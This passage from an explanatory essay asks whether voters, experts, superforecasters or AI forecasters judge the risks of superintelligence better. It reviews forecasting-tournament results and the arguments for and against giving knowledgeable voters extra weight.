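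Later evidence suggests that when voters made mistakes, they were mostly too cautious, such as when they refused fluoride at the time it did the most good or left a finished reactor idle. Someone who favours permitting superintelligence could fairly cite these mistakes as signs that voters overrate the dangers of new technologies. But none of these electorates faced a technology that could have prevented them from voting again, so we can't tell from their record whether they would have recognised one.

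## Do experts foresee AI better than the public?

A voter who can't judge superintelligence for herself could follow the experts, provided they judge it better than she would. Experts might know more about current AI systems, be better at predicting what AI will do over the next few years, or be better at judging how superintelligence would turn out for people in the long run. Her vote depends mostly on the long-run outcome, where the evidence for expert judgement is weakest.

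### Keeping score

Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, which raised the question of what "expert" meant. Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that specialists did hardly better in their own field than well-informed outsiders, and worse than simple statistical rules. In later forecasting tournaments, he and his colleagues found a small group who did well year after year, and called them superforecasters.

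The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't.

- If it rains, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.
- If it stays dry, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.

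Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the probability is b but announces a has an expected score of b(1 − b) + (a − b)². This is lowest, and so best, when a equals b, which gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster thinks rain is 60 per cent likely but says 90 per cent to sound decisive, she adds 0.09 to her expected score.

Nobody can score a forecast until the answer is known. One answer isn't enough to judge a forecaster, because a single dry day doesn't discredit someone who gave an 80 per cent chance of rain. A track record therefore needs many questions with known answers, and someone still has to decide whether those questions are comparable to ones about superintelligence.

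### Knowing today's systems

AI researchers surely know more about current systems than the public does, since most adults in the Searchlight survey couldn't say how a chatbot produces its answers. But an expert who knows how a system works doesn't always know what people can do with it.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the chatbots of mid-2025. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). For the group with chatbots, the median virologist predicted 40 per cent and the median superforecaster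 16 per cent. The result was 5.2 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the group without chatbots, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The virologists knew the laboratory work best but were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 of them, so the gap between the groups could also be partly luck. They were experts on viruses, not on AI. Still, the chatbots already existed, so the mistake concerned present systems, and most people in all three groups erred in the same direction.

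### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared AI specialists with superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on various threats to humanity, including about 30 who specialised in AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in a mixed team, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people more accurate.

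The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent. Neither group changed its forecasts much after months of argument in which participants were rewarded for persuading others.

That gap is large enough to change a vote. Someone who would support a ban if the risk exceeded 1 per cent should vote for it if they accept the specialists' figure, but against it if they accept the superforecasters'.

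Many of the experts took up the subject because they were already worried about extinction, so their 3 per cent estimate may partly reflect who chooses to study it. The superforecasters had earned that title on questions that resolve within about a year, such as those about elections and wars, so each group had a decent reason to discount the other's estimate.

In 2024, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues reported on a smaller follow-up by the institute, in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk spent weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow that gap by only about one percentage point on average. The two groups were closer on the chance of severe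 harm from AI over the next thousand years, including population collapse and widespread misery, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40. Part of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which is easier to test than whether things would go badly.

### The first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred.

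| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the experts' Brier score would be about 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, where lower is better. An uninformed forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.25.

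The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they almost certainly weren't. One mistaken belief, that language models would improve slowly, could explain all four misses, in which case the evidence is much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

On climate technology the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were further off. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and they turned out to be right about AI and wrong about hydrogen.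 So it isn't clear that the AI specialists saw something the others missed. They may just have had the usual enthusiasm for their own subject, in a field that did progress quickly.

Across all the resolved questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put it at about the third percentile. This is good evidence that experts predict near-term events better than the public does, though forecasting skill seems to help about as much as expertise.

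It's also less impressive than it sounds, because individual participants of either kind failed to beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so a member of the public could have matched the experts on them by using these rules.

### When does the group beat its members?

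The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The medians may have been more accurate than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

The arithmetic is easiest to see with the average, which behaves much like the median when nobody's forecast is extreme. On any question,

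score of the average forecast = average of the members' scores − variance of their forecasts.

Suppose one person says 20 per cent, another says 80 per cent, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Their average forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25, so combining the forecasts lowers the score by 0.09. On the Olympiad question, the two groups said 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. Their average forecast of 5.45 per cent lowers the score by only 0.001, because the two forecasts were close together and wrong in the same direction.

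Combining forecasts, like adding voters, therefore removes the mistakes people make separately but keeps the ones they share. Larger collections of forecasts fit this pattern. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (October 2026) reported on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

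### Experts, superforecasters and public on the same questions

Since 2025 the institute has also run a regular survey that asks all three groups the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that it began with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies.

The table uses survey waves from April to June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The first two rows use a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time.

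| Median forecast or share of group | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task length by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI manages eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

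The public expected slower progress and fewer disasters than the other two groups, but was also less hopeful about the overall effect. A voter can consistently hold all these views, for example if she worries more about jobs and friendships than about accidents. The public is therefore not simply more frightened of AI than the experts are.

Superforecasters also changed their minds the most. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Superforecasters who answered both times raised their ratings by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters seem to have noticed that they had been too slow, and noticing such errors is part of being a good forecaster.

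### Forecasts against AI progress

When the April survey opened, the longest task length METR had measured at 80 per cent success was an hour and a half. Before the survey closed in May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In three weeks, the record had risen nearly to the levels that all three groups forecast for December.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts that proved too low, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and thought himself bolder than most, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In Planned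 Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher wrote in February that the software predictions they had made for 2026 on 14 January "already feel much too conservative".

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. (These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) In 2025, experts on the panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters still gave this only a 5 per cent chance of happening that year. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

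In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, specialists did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies came closest, erring only slightly towards optimism. But company heads also have the most to gain from being believed, so their advice is not disinterested. They have also made some famous mistakes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts five prominent predictions that had been settled by September 2026, four of which were wrong because they were too bold. One was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they help explain why sensible people discounted company heads' other forecasts.

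Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. In the virus experiment, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices. Voters deciding on superintelligence would have to judge both AI's performance and its wider effects. So far, people have underestimated how well AI would do on tests and in its own industry, but their predictions about its effects elsewhere have been more accurate or too high.

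### Forecasts from AI systems

A voter in 2026 can consult AI forecasters as well as human ones. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which compares AI and human forecasts on questions that nobody can yet answer and scores them as the answers come in. In 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every AI model. By October 2025 it ranked 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better).

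The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The humans in this comparison last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to object, but the point is fair.

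A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus gives a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie. A year earlier the margin was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

Some of this skill comes from prediction markets, which supply about half of ForecastBench's questions and let forecasters see the current price. *The copier line* calculates that an entry that only repeated that price would score 70.9 out of 100. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly below that. The superforecasters' median was 4.7 points above it, and Cassi's system was 5.7 points above it. Forecasters have no such price to copy for the long-run effects of superintelligence, or at least not a very informative one.

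Alexander raises two further difficulties. AI forecasters, like human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress. AI systems had also done significantly worse a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if somebody did something, than on ordinary ones, and the specialists Alexander talked to thought they were still behind the best humans. "If we ban superintelligence, how much safer will people be?" is a conditional question, so an AI system that predicts elections as well as anyone might be a worse adviser on this ballot than its record suggests.

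### The same experts, asked differently

Long-run forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart.

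The survey's questions about danger had the same problem. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Other researchers were asked about the chance of such an outcome because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than to happen at all. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to picture.

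The public's estimates can shift much more with the way a question is asked. In a follow-up to its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was about 5 per cent. When it showed others the odds of various rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. It's hard to call either number a belief, since people who have never had to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance may just be choosing whatever looks small on the scale provided.

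Even a careful survey of experts can produce a misleading forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of the preceding years. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute running the panel first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why the two differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23 per cent likely, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid progress" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't. She should then answer 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel's choices because such predictions can be scored. Nobody knows, though, whether respondents were predicting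 those choices or giving the probability of rapid progress itself.

Headline reports of forecasts can also leave out a condition. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Someone who holds both views gives AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80), not 50 per cent.

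### What a good record is worth in the long run

In the 2022 tournament, people who predicted the next three years well had about the same views on extinction as everyone else. Their views should have differed if they also saw the next eighty years more clearly. The correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every risk the institute checked. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried about AI than the least accurate quarter. In the virus experiment, too, the best predictors' estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak differed little from everyone else's.

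This doesn't prove that all long-run forecasts are equally good, because thirty-eight questions is a small sample and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may be the wrong skill to test. But the result leaves a voter without a way to pick the right expert, and she needs one because experts disagree so much. In the panel's early surveys, about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

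Forecasters with a good short-term record can still help with part of the question. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow until 2030, and 10 per cent if it was rapid. A voter who accepts both figures and thinks rapid progress is 20 per cent likely would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent. If forecasters with an excellent record on AI convince her that rapid progress is 80 per cent likely, her estimate rises to 8.4 per cent. Their record gives her good reason to listen to them about the speed of progress, but it isn't evidence about whether the 10 per cent should have been 1 or 50.

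Experts have also forecast the benefits a voter would give up by slowing AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the newest survey, from June and July 2026. Experts expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow, but they expected people to be hardly any more satisfied with their lives in either case. These are thoughtful guesses by informed people, but no one has ever tested anybody's ability to make them.

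Evidence about speed settles some disagreements. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a small study in which experts and superforecasters were told to assume that AI was outperforming human researchers on month-long projects. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance that AI development would then speed up threefold, with median estimates of 20.5 per cent for experts and 18 per cent for superforecasters. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who earned their reputation by predicting what AI systems could do have a worse record on politics, the economy and culture, and that these increasingly determine how AI turns out. Whether rival countries would respect a ban is a political question, so a voter shouldn't expect a good record of predicting benchmark results to carry over to it.

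Waiting won't produce a useful track record on the extinction question either. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent were equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2101, she should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 50.7 per cent, because survival was very likely under both estimates. The superforecasters would have the better Brier score even if the specialists had been right about the risk.

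The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The answer will be another test of who foresaw the speed of AI progress, but not of who was right about whether people can control the resulting AI.

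## Would giving more power to the knowledgeable improve the decision?

If experts judge questions about superintelligence even slightly better than the public does, a country might decide better by giving the experts' votes more weight. Political philosophers call this epistocracy, a system in which political power depends partly on knowledge or competence. Most people's first objection is that it's unfair, but it could also fail at its purpose of getting more decisions right.

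### From Plato's ship to the voter exam

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. The owner, who stands for the citizens, is big and strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation, and they call the only man who has studied it a useless stargazer. Plato concludes that philosophers should rule.

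Plato's comparison of rulers to navigators is easy to accept because people find out when bad navigators run aground. Nobody has a comparable track record with superintelligence. Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* credits Aristotle with an early reply to Plato, that even the wisest person would usually decide better together with the next wisest few.

John Stuart Mill wanted to keep everyone's vote but give educated people more than one. In an 1859 pamphlet, he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. On Estlund's reading, Mill wanted to stop the largest class from passing laws in its own favour without persuading anyone else, and he thought institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. Mill didn't think this would insult people with one vote. *Rejecting Mill on Plural Votes* (2013) quotes his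 distinction between having a smaller say and having none: "Everyone has a right to feel insulted by being made a nobody".

Caplan, the economist who found that voters' economic errors lean in one direction, suggested several remedies in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. Governments could stop encouraging everyone to vote, require voters to pass a test of economic literacy, or give extra votes to people who pass one. He also imagined letting the president's economic advisers strike down bad economic laws, as the Supreme Court strikes down unconstitutional ones.

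The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best-known modern case for giving more power to the knowledgeable. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he describes a jury that ignores the evidence, one that believes bizarre conspiracy theories, and one that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that none of their verdicts would bind the defendant, even if the defendant were guilty or the jury had handled its other cases well. Brennan's competence principle is that people have a right not to have momentous decisions forced on them by incompetent or unreasonable people, or in an incompetent way. Voters also force momentous decisions on others, so he concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate.

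Brennan judges an electorate by how it decides, rather than by how often it is right, which is the standard in Condorcet's jury theorem. Voters who toss coins therefore fail Brennan's test even when they pick the correct option.

Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?* (2016) lists ways to give the knowledgeable more power that Brennan discusses in a draft of his book *Against Democracy*. A state could restrict the vote to people who pass a test, or give better-informed people extra votes. It could let an informed body veto laws passed by the ordinary process. It could choose voters by lot and make them prepare before voting. Or it could let everybody vote, quiz them as they do, and use the scores to simulate what an informed public would choose.

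In a hypothetical electorate, half the voters are young and half are old, and they are voting on a ban on superintelligence. Forty per cent of young voters do well on the quiz, and 50 per cent of those support the ban, compared with 60 per cent of the other young voters. Only 10 per cent of old voters do well, and 70 per cent of those support the ban, compared with 40 per cent of the other old voters. In an ordinary count, the ban gets 49.5 per cent and fails. It gets 54 per cent among the high scorers, most of whom are young. The simulation gives the two age groups equal weight, and the ban passes with 60 per cent.

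The simulation relies on the few old people who did well, and assumes that the others would vote like them if they knew more. Althaus's method has the same weakness.

A veto held by an informed body protects existing law. It would keep superintelligence legal if the ballot proposed a ban, and banned if the ballot proposed permission. Suppose the public judges a proposed law correctly with probability 0.7 and the informed body with probability 0.9, independently. With the veto, a good law passes with probability 0.63 instead of 0.7, and a bad one with probability 0.03 instead of 0.3. The veto is worthwhile if passing a bad law would do much more harm than losing a good one. On superintelligence, people disagree about which mistake would be worse.

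Brennan thinks there are good grounds to presume that some feasible form of epistocracy would outperform democracy, but he says the evidence doesn't settle the question because nobody has tried the most promising forms.

### The best weight for each vote

A theorem that Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 seems to support unequal votes. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, state its assumptions. Voters judge independently, both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and somebody knows each voter's competence p. The rule with the lowest chance of error then gives each vote the weight

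log(p/(1 − p)),

and picks the option with the larger total.

As in Condorcet's formula for the margin, a vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of their option by p/(1 − p). This factor is 9 for a voter at 0.9 and 1.5 for a voter at 0.6. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of its factor combines the evidence correctly, because adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the factors. The weights are 2.197 and 0.405, so the voter at 0.9 should get about 5.4 times the weight of the voter at 0.6, and a voter at 0.5 should get none.

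Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* describes a patient who must choose between two treatments. Four interns each have a 0.6 chance of recommending the right one, and a specialist has a 0.75 chance. The patient survives with probability 0.734 if he follows the majority of the five, and 0.75 if he follows the specialist. The best rule is to follow the specialist unless all four interns recommend the other treatment, which raises his chance of survival to 0.763.

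The gain is only three percentage points, even when everything is known. It could be smaller still in a large electorate. If millions of independent voters are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is almost certain to be right, so weighting can add little. The formula doesn't justify rule by a few, either. An expert who is right 99 times in 100 gets a weight of 4.6, so if independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6 oppose the expert by a margin of twelve votes, the voters should win.

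The mathematical case for epistocracy in a country therefore depends on the claim that voters share their errors or that their average competence is below one half. Suppose half of a large electorate has a competence of 0.6 and the other half 0.38. The average is 0.49, so the majority is almost certainly wrong. If each voter in the more competent half gets two votes, the expected share of correct votes is (2 × 0.6 + 0.38)/3 = 0.527, and the majority is almost certainly right.

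But a real test would sort people imperfectly. If 70 per cent of those with double votes were really from the better half, the share of correct votes would be 0.505, which is still a majority. At 60 per cent it would be 0.497, and the electorate would go wrong again despite having given up equal votes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) studies this sort of measurement error and also considers limiting the weights, because the mathematically best ones could cause problems in practice. For example, a voter who is more likely to be wrong than right gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the side she opposes.

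### When nobody knows who is competent

Giving an expert extra weight can do more harm if her competence is overestimated than good if it is judged correctly. Suppose the specialist is no better than the interns, but the patient still follows her unless all four disagree. He survives with probability 0.636, compared with 0.683 if he follows a simple majority of the five. The mistake lowers his chance of survival by about 4.6 percentage points, whereas the extra weight raises it by 2.9 points if she is as good as he thinks. He should therefore give her the extra weight only if he is at least 62 per cent confident that her probability of being right is 0.75 and not 0.6.

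Berend and Kontorovich show that when voters' competences are unknown, no rule is best for every set of competences they might have. If each person's competence is instead estimated from a record, somebody who has answered all of five past questions correctly has an estimated competence of one, and the formula gives that person infinite weight. Even with a hundred questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a voter at 0.6 could easily look like one at 0.7. Another option is to have people rate the experts, as in the model of *Towards Group Learning* (2022), where judges score experts by how competent they seem. The result then depends on whether the judges can recognise competence.

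Mulligan proposes to estimate voters' competence without knowing any correct answers, by comparing how people have voted across many elections. His procedure starts with rough guesses of everyone's competence, uses them to estimate which options were probably correct, revises the competence estimates to fit, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In his simulated example of seven voters and eleven elections, simple majorities were right six times, while weighting the votes using these estimates gave the right result all eleven times.

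This impressive result depends on the voters' errors being independent. The procedure assumes that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong, and it gives more weight to people who tend to agree with the rest. If most people have read the same false story, it will rate them as competent and the few who doubted the story as incompetent. It also requires officials to record how every citizen voted. Mulligan would let only the voting authority see those records, and suggests keeping each person's competence rating secret, even from that person. He says he has no idea whether the scheme would produce better results.

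Experts' shared errors cause a similar problem. Suppose a hundred experts are each right with probability 0.9, but all rely on the same theory and so always agree. Together they provide no more information than one expert, so they should get a combined weight of 2.2. An official who treats them as independent will give them 220. They will then outvote a thousand independent citizens who are each right with probability 0.6 every time, and the country will be right 90 per cent of the time. The citizens alone would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

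*Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) considers numerical estimates from experts who divide into independent camps of like-minded people. In that case, the best method is to average the estimates within each camp, then weight the camps. For estimates about superintelligence, this would prevent a camp from gaining influence just by having more members. It would also require someone to decide who belonged to which camp.

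An epistocrat can fairly reply that the public shares its errors too, so millions of voters who use the same few sources also count as only a handful of independent ones. Experts then only need to be more accurate than that handful, and nothing in the formula implies that they aren't.

### Who made the experts boss?

According to Brennan, Estlund divides the case for epistocracy into three claims: that some political questions have correct answers, that some people know those answers better than others, and that their knowledge justifies giving them authority. Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a nutritionist may know what you should eat without being entitled to make you eat it.

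Brennan replies that he doesn't need the third claim. In a comment on the blog Econlib (2011), he distinguishes the claim Estlund attacks, that expertise is a reason to give someone power, from his own, which is only that incompetence is a reason to keep someone from having power over others. This difference seems real if the state only disqualifies the worst-informed voters, but it is harder to see how it would justify extra votes for professors.

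Both sides of this exchange accept that experts could decide more accurately. According to Brennan, Estlund agrees that handing the right issues to the right experts would lead to better decisions. But Estlund thinks it is difficult to know which experts to rely on for which issues and to justify the choice to everyone. He thinks nobody should hold power over others on grounds that a reasonable person could reject, and that reasonable people will always disagree about what a test of competence should contain.

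Brennan himself gives the example of a woman who knows nothing about the candidates but could vote well by following the advice of her clever, sensible sister. She would still fail the exam. With AI, reasonable people would disagree more about what the exam should test. One would test whether voters know how developers train a model, and another would test whether they know why arms treaties fail.

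Brennan replies that democracies already accept a disputed line, because a voting age of eighteen excludes some competent seventeen-year-olds. He thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as that, and much less unjust than letting incompetent voters decide. Estlund admits that the exclusion of children is an important challenge to his argument. But age is hard to manipulate, and everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, while some people would never pass the exam, however often they took it.

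Officials in the American South manipulated literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Brennan concedes that a voter exam invites abuse, that a party in power could use it to exclude its opponents, and that a badly run exam could produce worse results than universal suffrage. He suggests trying one first in a single state with relatively little corruption, such as New Hampshire.

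A trial like that could show whether officials marked the papers fairly and who failed, but not whether the people who passed were right about superintelligence. The temptation to interfere would also be strong, because a company seeking permission could lobby for more questions on programming, and a campaign for a ban could lobby for more on accidents.

### Could the people who pass be worse judges?

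Estlund's demographic objection is about accuracy as well as fairness. He grants that education may help people rule wisely, but says the educated may also share some trait that makes them worse at it. For instance, if they were more racist than others, that could outweigh the benefit of their education. A state could correct for the group's race, class and sex, as Brennan's simulation would. Estlund answers that other harmful traits may be impossible to measure, and that some may not have occurred to anyone.

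In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens use statins, which lower the risk of heart disease, to explain the underlying mistake. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at high risk. In the same way, knowledge can make each person who has it a better voter than they would otherwise be, while knowledgeable people as a group are still worse voters than the rest.

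Suppose learning about AI adds ten percentage points to anyone's chance of voting correctly. The people who learn most about it are enthusiasts, who would be right 45 per cent of the time without the knowledge and are right 55 per cent of the time with it. Everyone else is right 58 per cent of the time. An exam that selected the enthusiasts would lower the average accuracy of voters, even though the knowledge it tested helps people vote correctly. The same could happen with people who study AI because it frightens them. These figures are invented, but few people study AI for years without having strong feelings about it to begin with.

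Ingham and Wiens report that Brennan answered the demographic objection in 2018 by pointing out that people mostly don't vote out of self-interest, so a privileged electorate wouldn't just favour itself. They reply that self-interest is only one source of bias. Partisans learn political facts partly to win arguments, so a test of those facts selects for partisans. Conscientious people may do better in exams and also lean conservative, which would help or hurt the decision depending on which side was right.

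They conclude only that nobody has given a good reason to expect informed voters to be better, and they don't say that informed voters are worse. This doubt doesn't extend to surgeons or pilots, because hospitals and airlines can check their results. To check whether high scorers vote correctly more often, researchers would need political questions with agreed answers. Anyone arguing for an exam on superintelligence would need those questions to be much like the ones voters would face about superintelligence.

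### Does diversity beat ability?

In *Democratic Reason* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore gives a reason to include everyone even if experts are individually better judges. She argues that a large, inclusive group brings more ways of looking at a problem than a small expert group, and that nobody can know in advance whose view will matter. She relies partly on 2004 work by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

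Hong and Page simulated problem solvers searching for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver had its own set of three step lengths. From any position, it checked the numbers that many places ahead, moved if it found a higher one, and stopped when it couldn't improve. In a team, each solver started where the last one stopped. Teams of ten solvers picked at random did slightly better on average than teams of the ten that had done best individually. The best solvers used similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

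Their theorem covers a more general case. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that solvers never move to a worse one, that for every answer short of the best, some solver can improve on it, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. If a very large pool of solvers is drawn at random from the available types, with repeats, its top performers will all be copies of the single best solver and will get stuck where it does. A large enough random group will contain every type, so someone can always improve the answer until the group reaches the best one.

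The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this work in 2014. She argued that the proof contained errors, that a corrected version of the theorem was trivial, and that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness more than of diversity. Her complaint about triviality seems fair, because the theorem compares many copies of one imperfect solver with a group that is assumed to include someone who can make progress wherever another member gets stuck. Mulligan cites Thompson as having shown that the theorem is unsound.

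Later simulations gave more support to the general idea. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer reported that groups chosen for the variety of their methods did better than groups chosen at random, so randomness wasn't the whole explanation. But in the same year Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the best individuals regained their advantage when the problem was less random. Expertise is more useful on such problems because a method that works in one place also works nearby.

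People disagree about whether superintelligence is that kind of problem. If controlling it is much like controlling present systems, the engineers who work on those systems should do well. If the problem is mostly about how companies, armies and voters will behave, a group of engineers could all miss what a diplomat or a union official would see at once.

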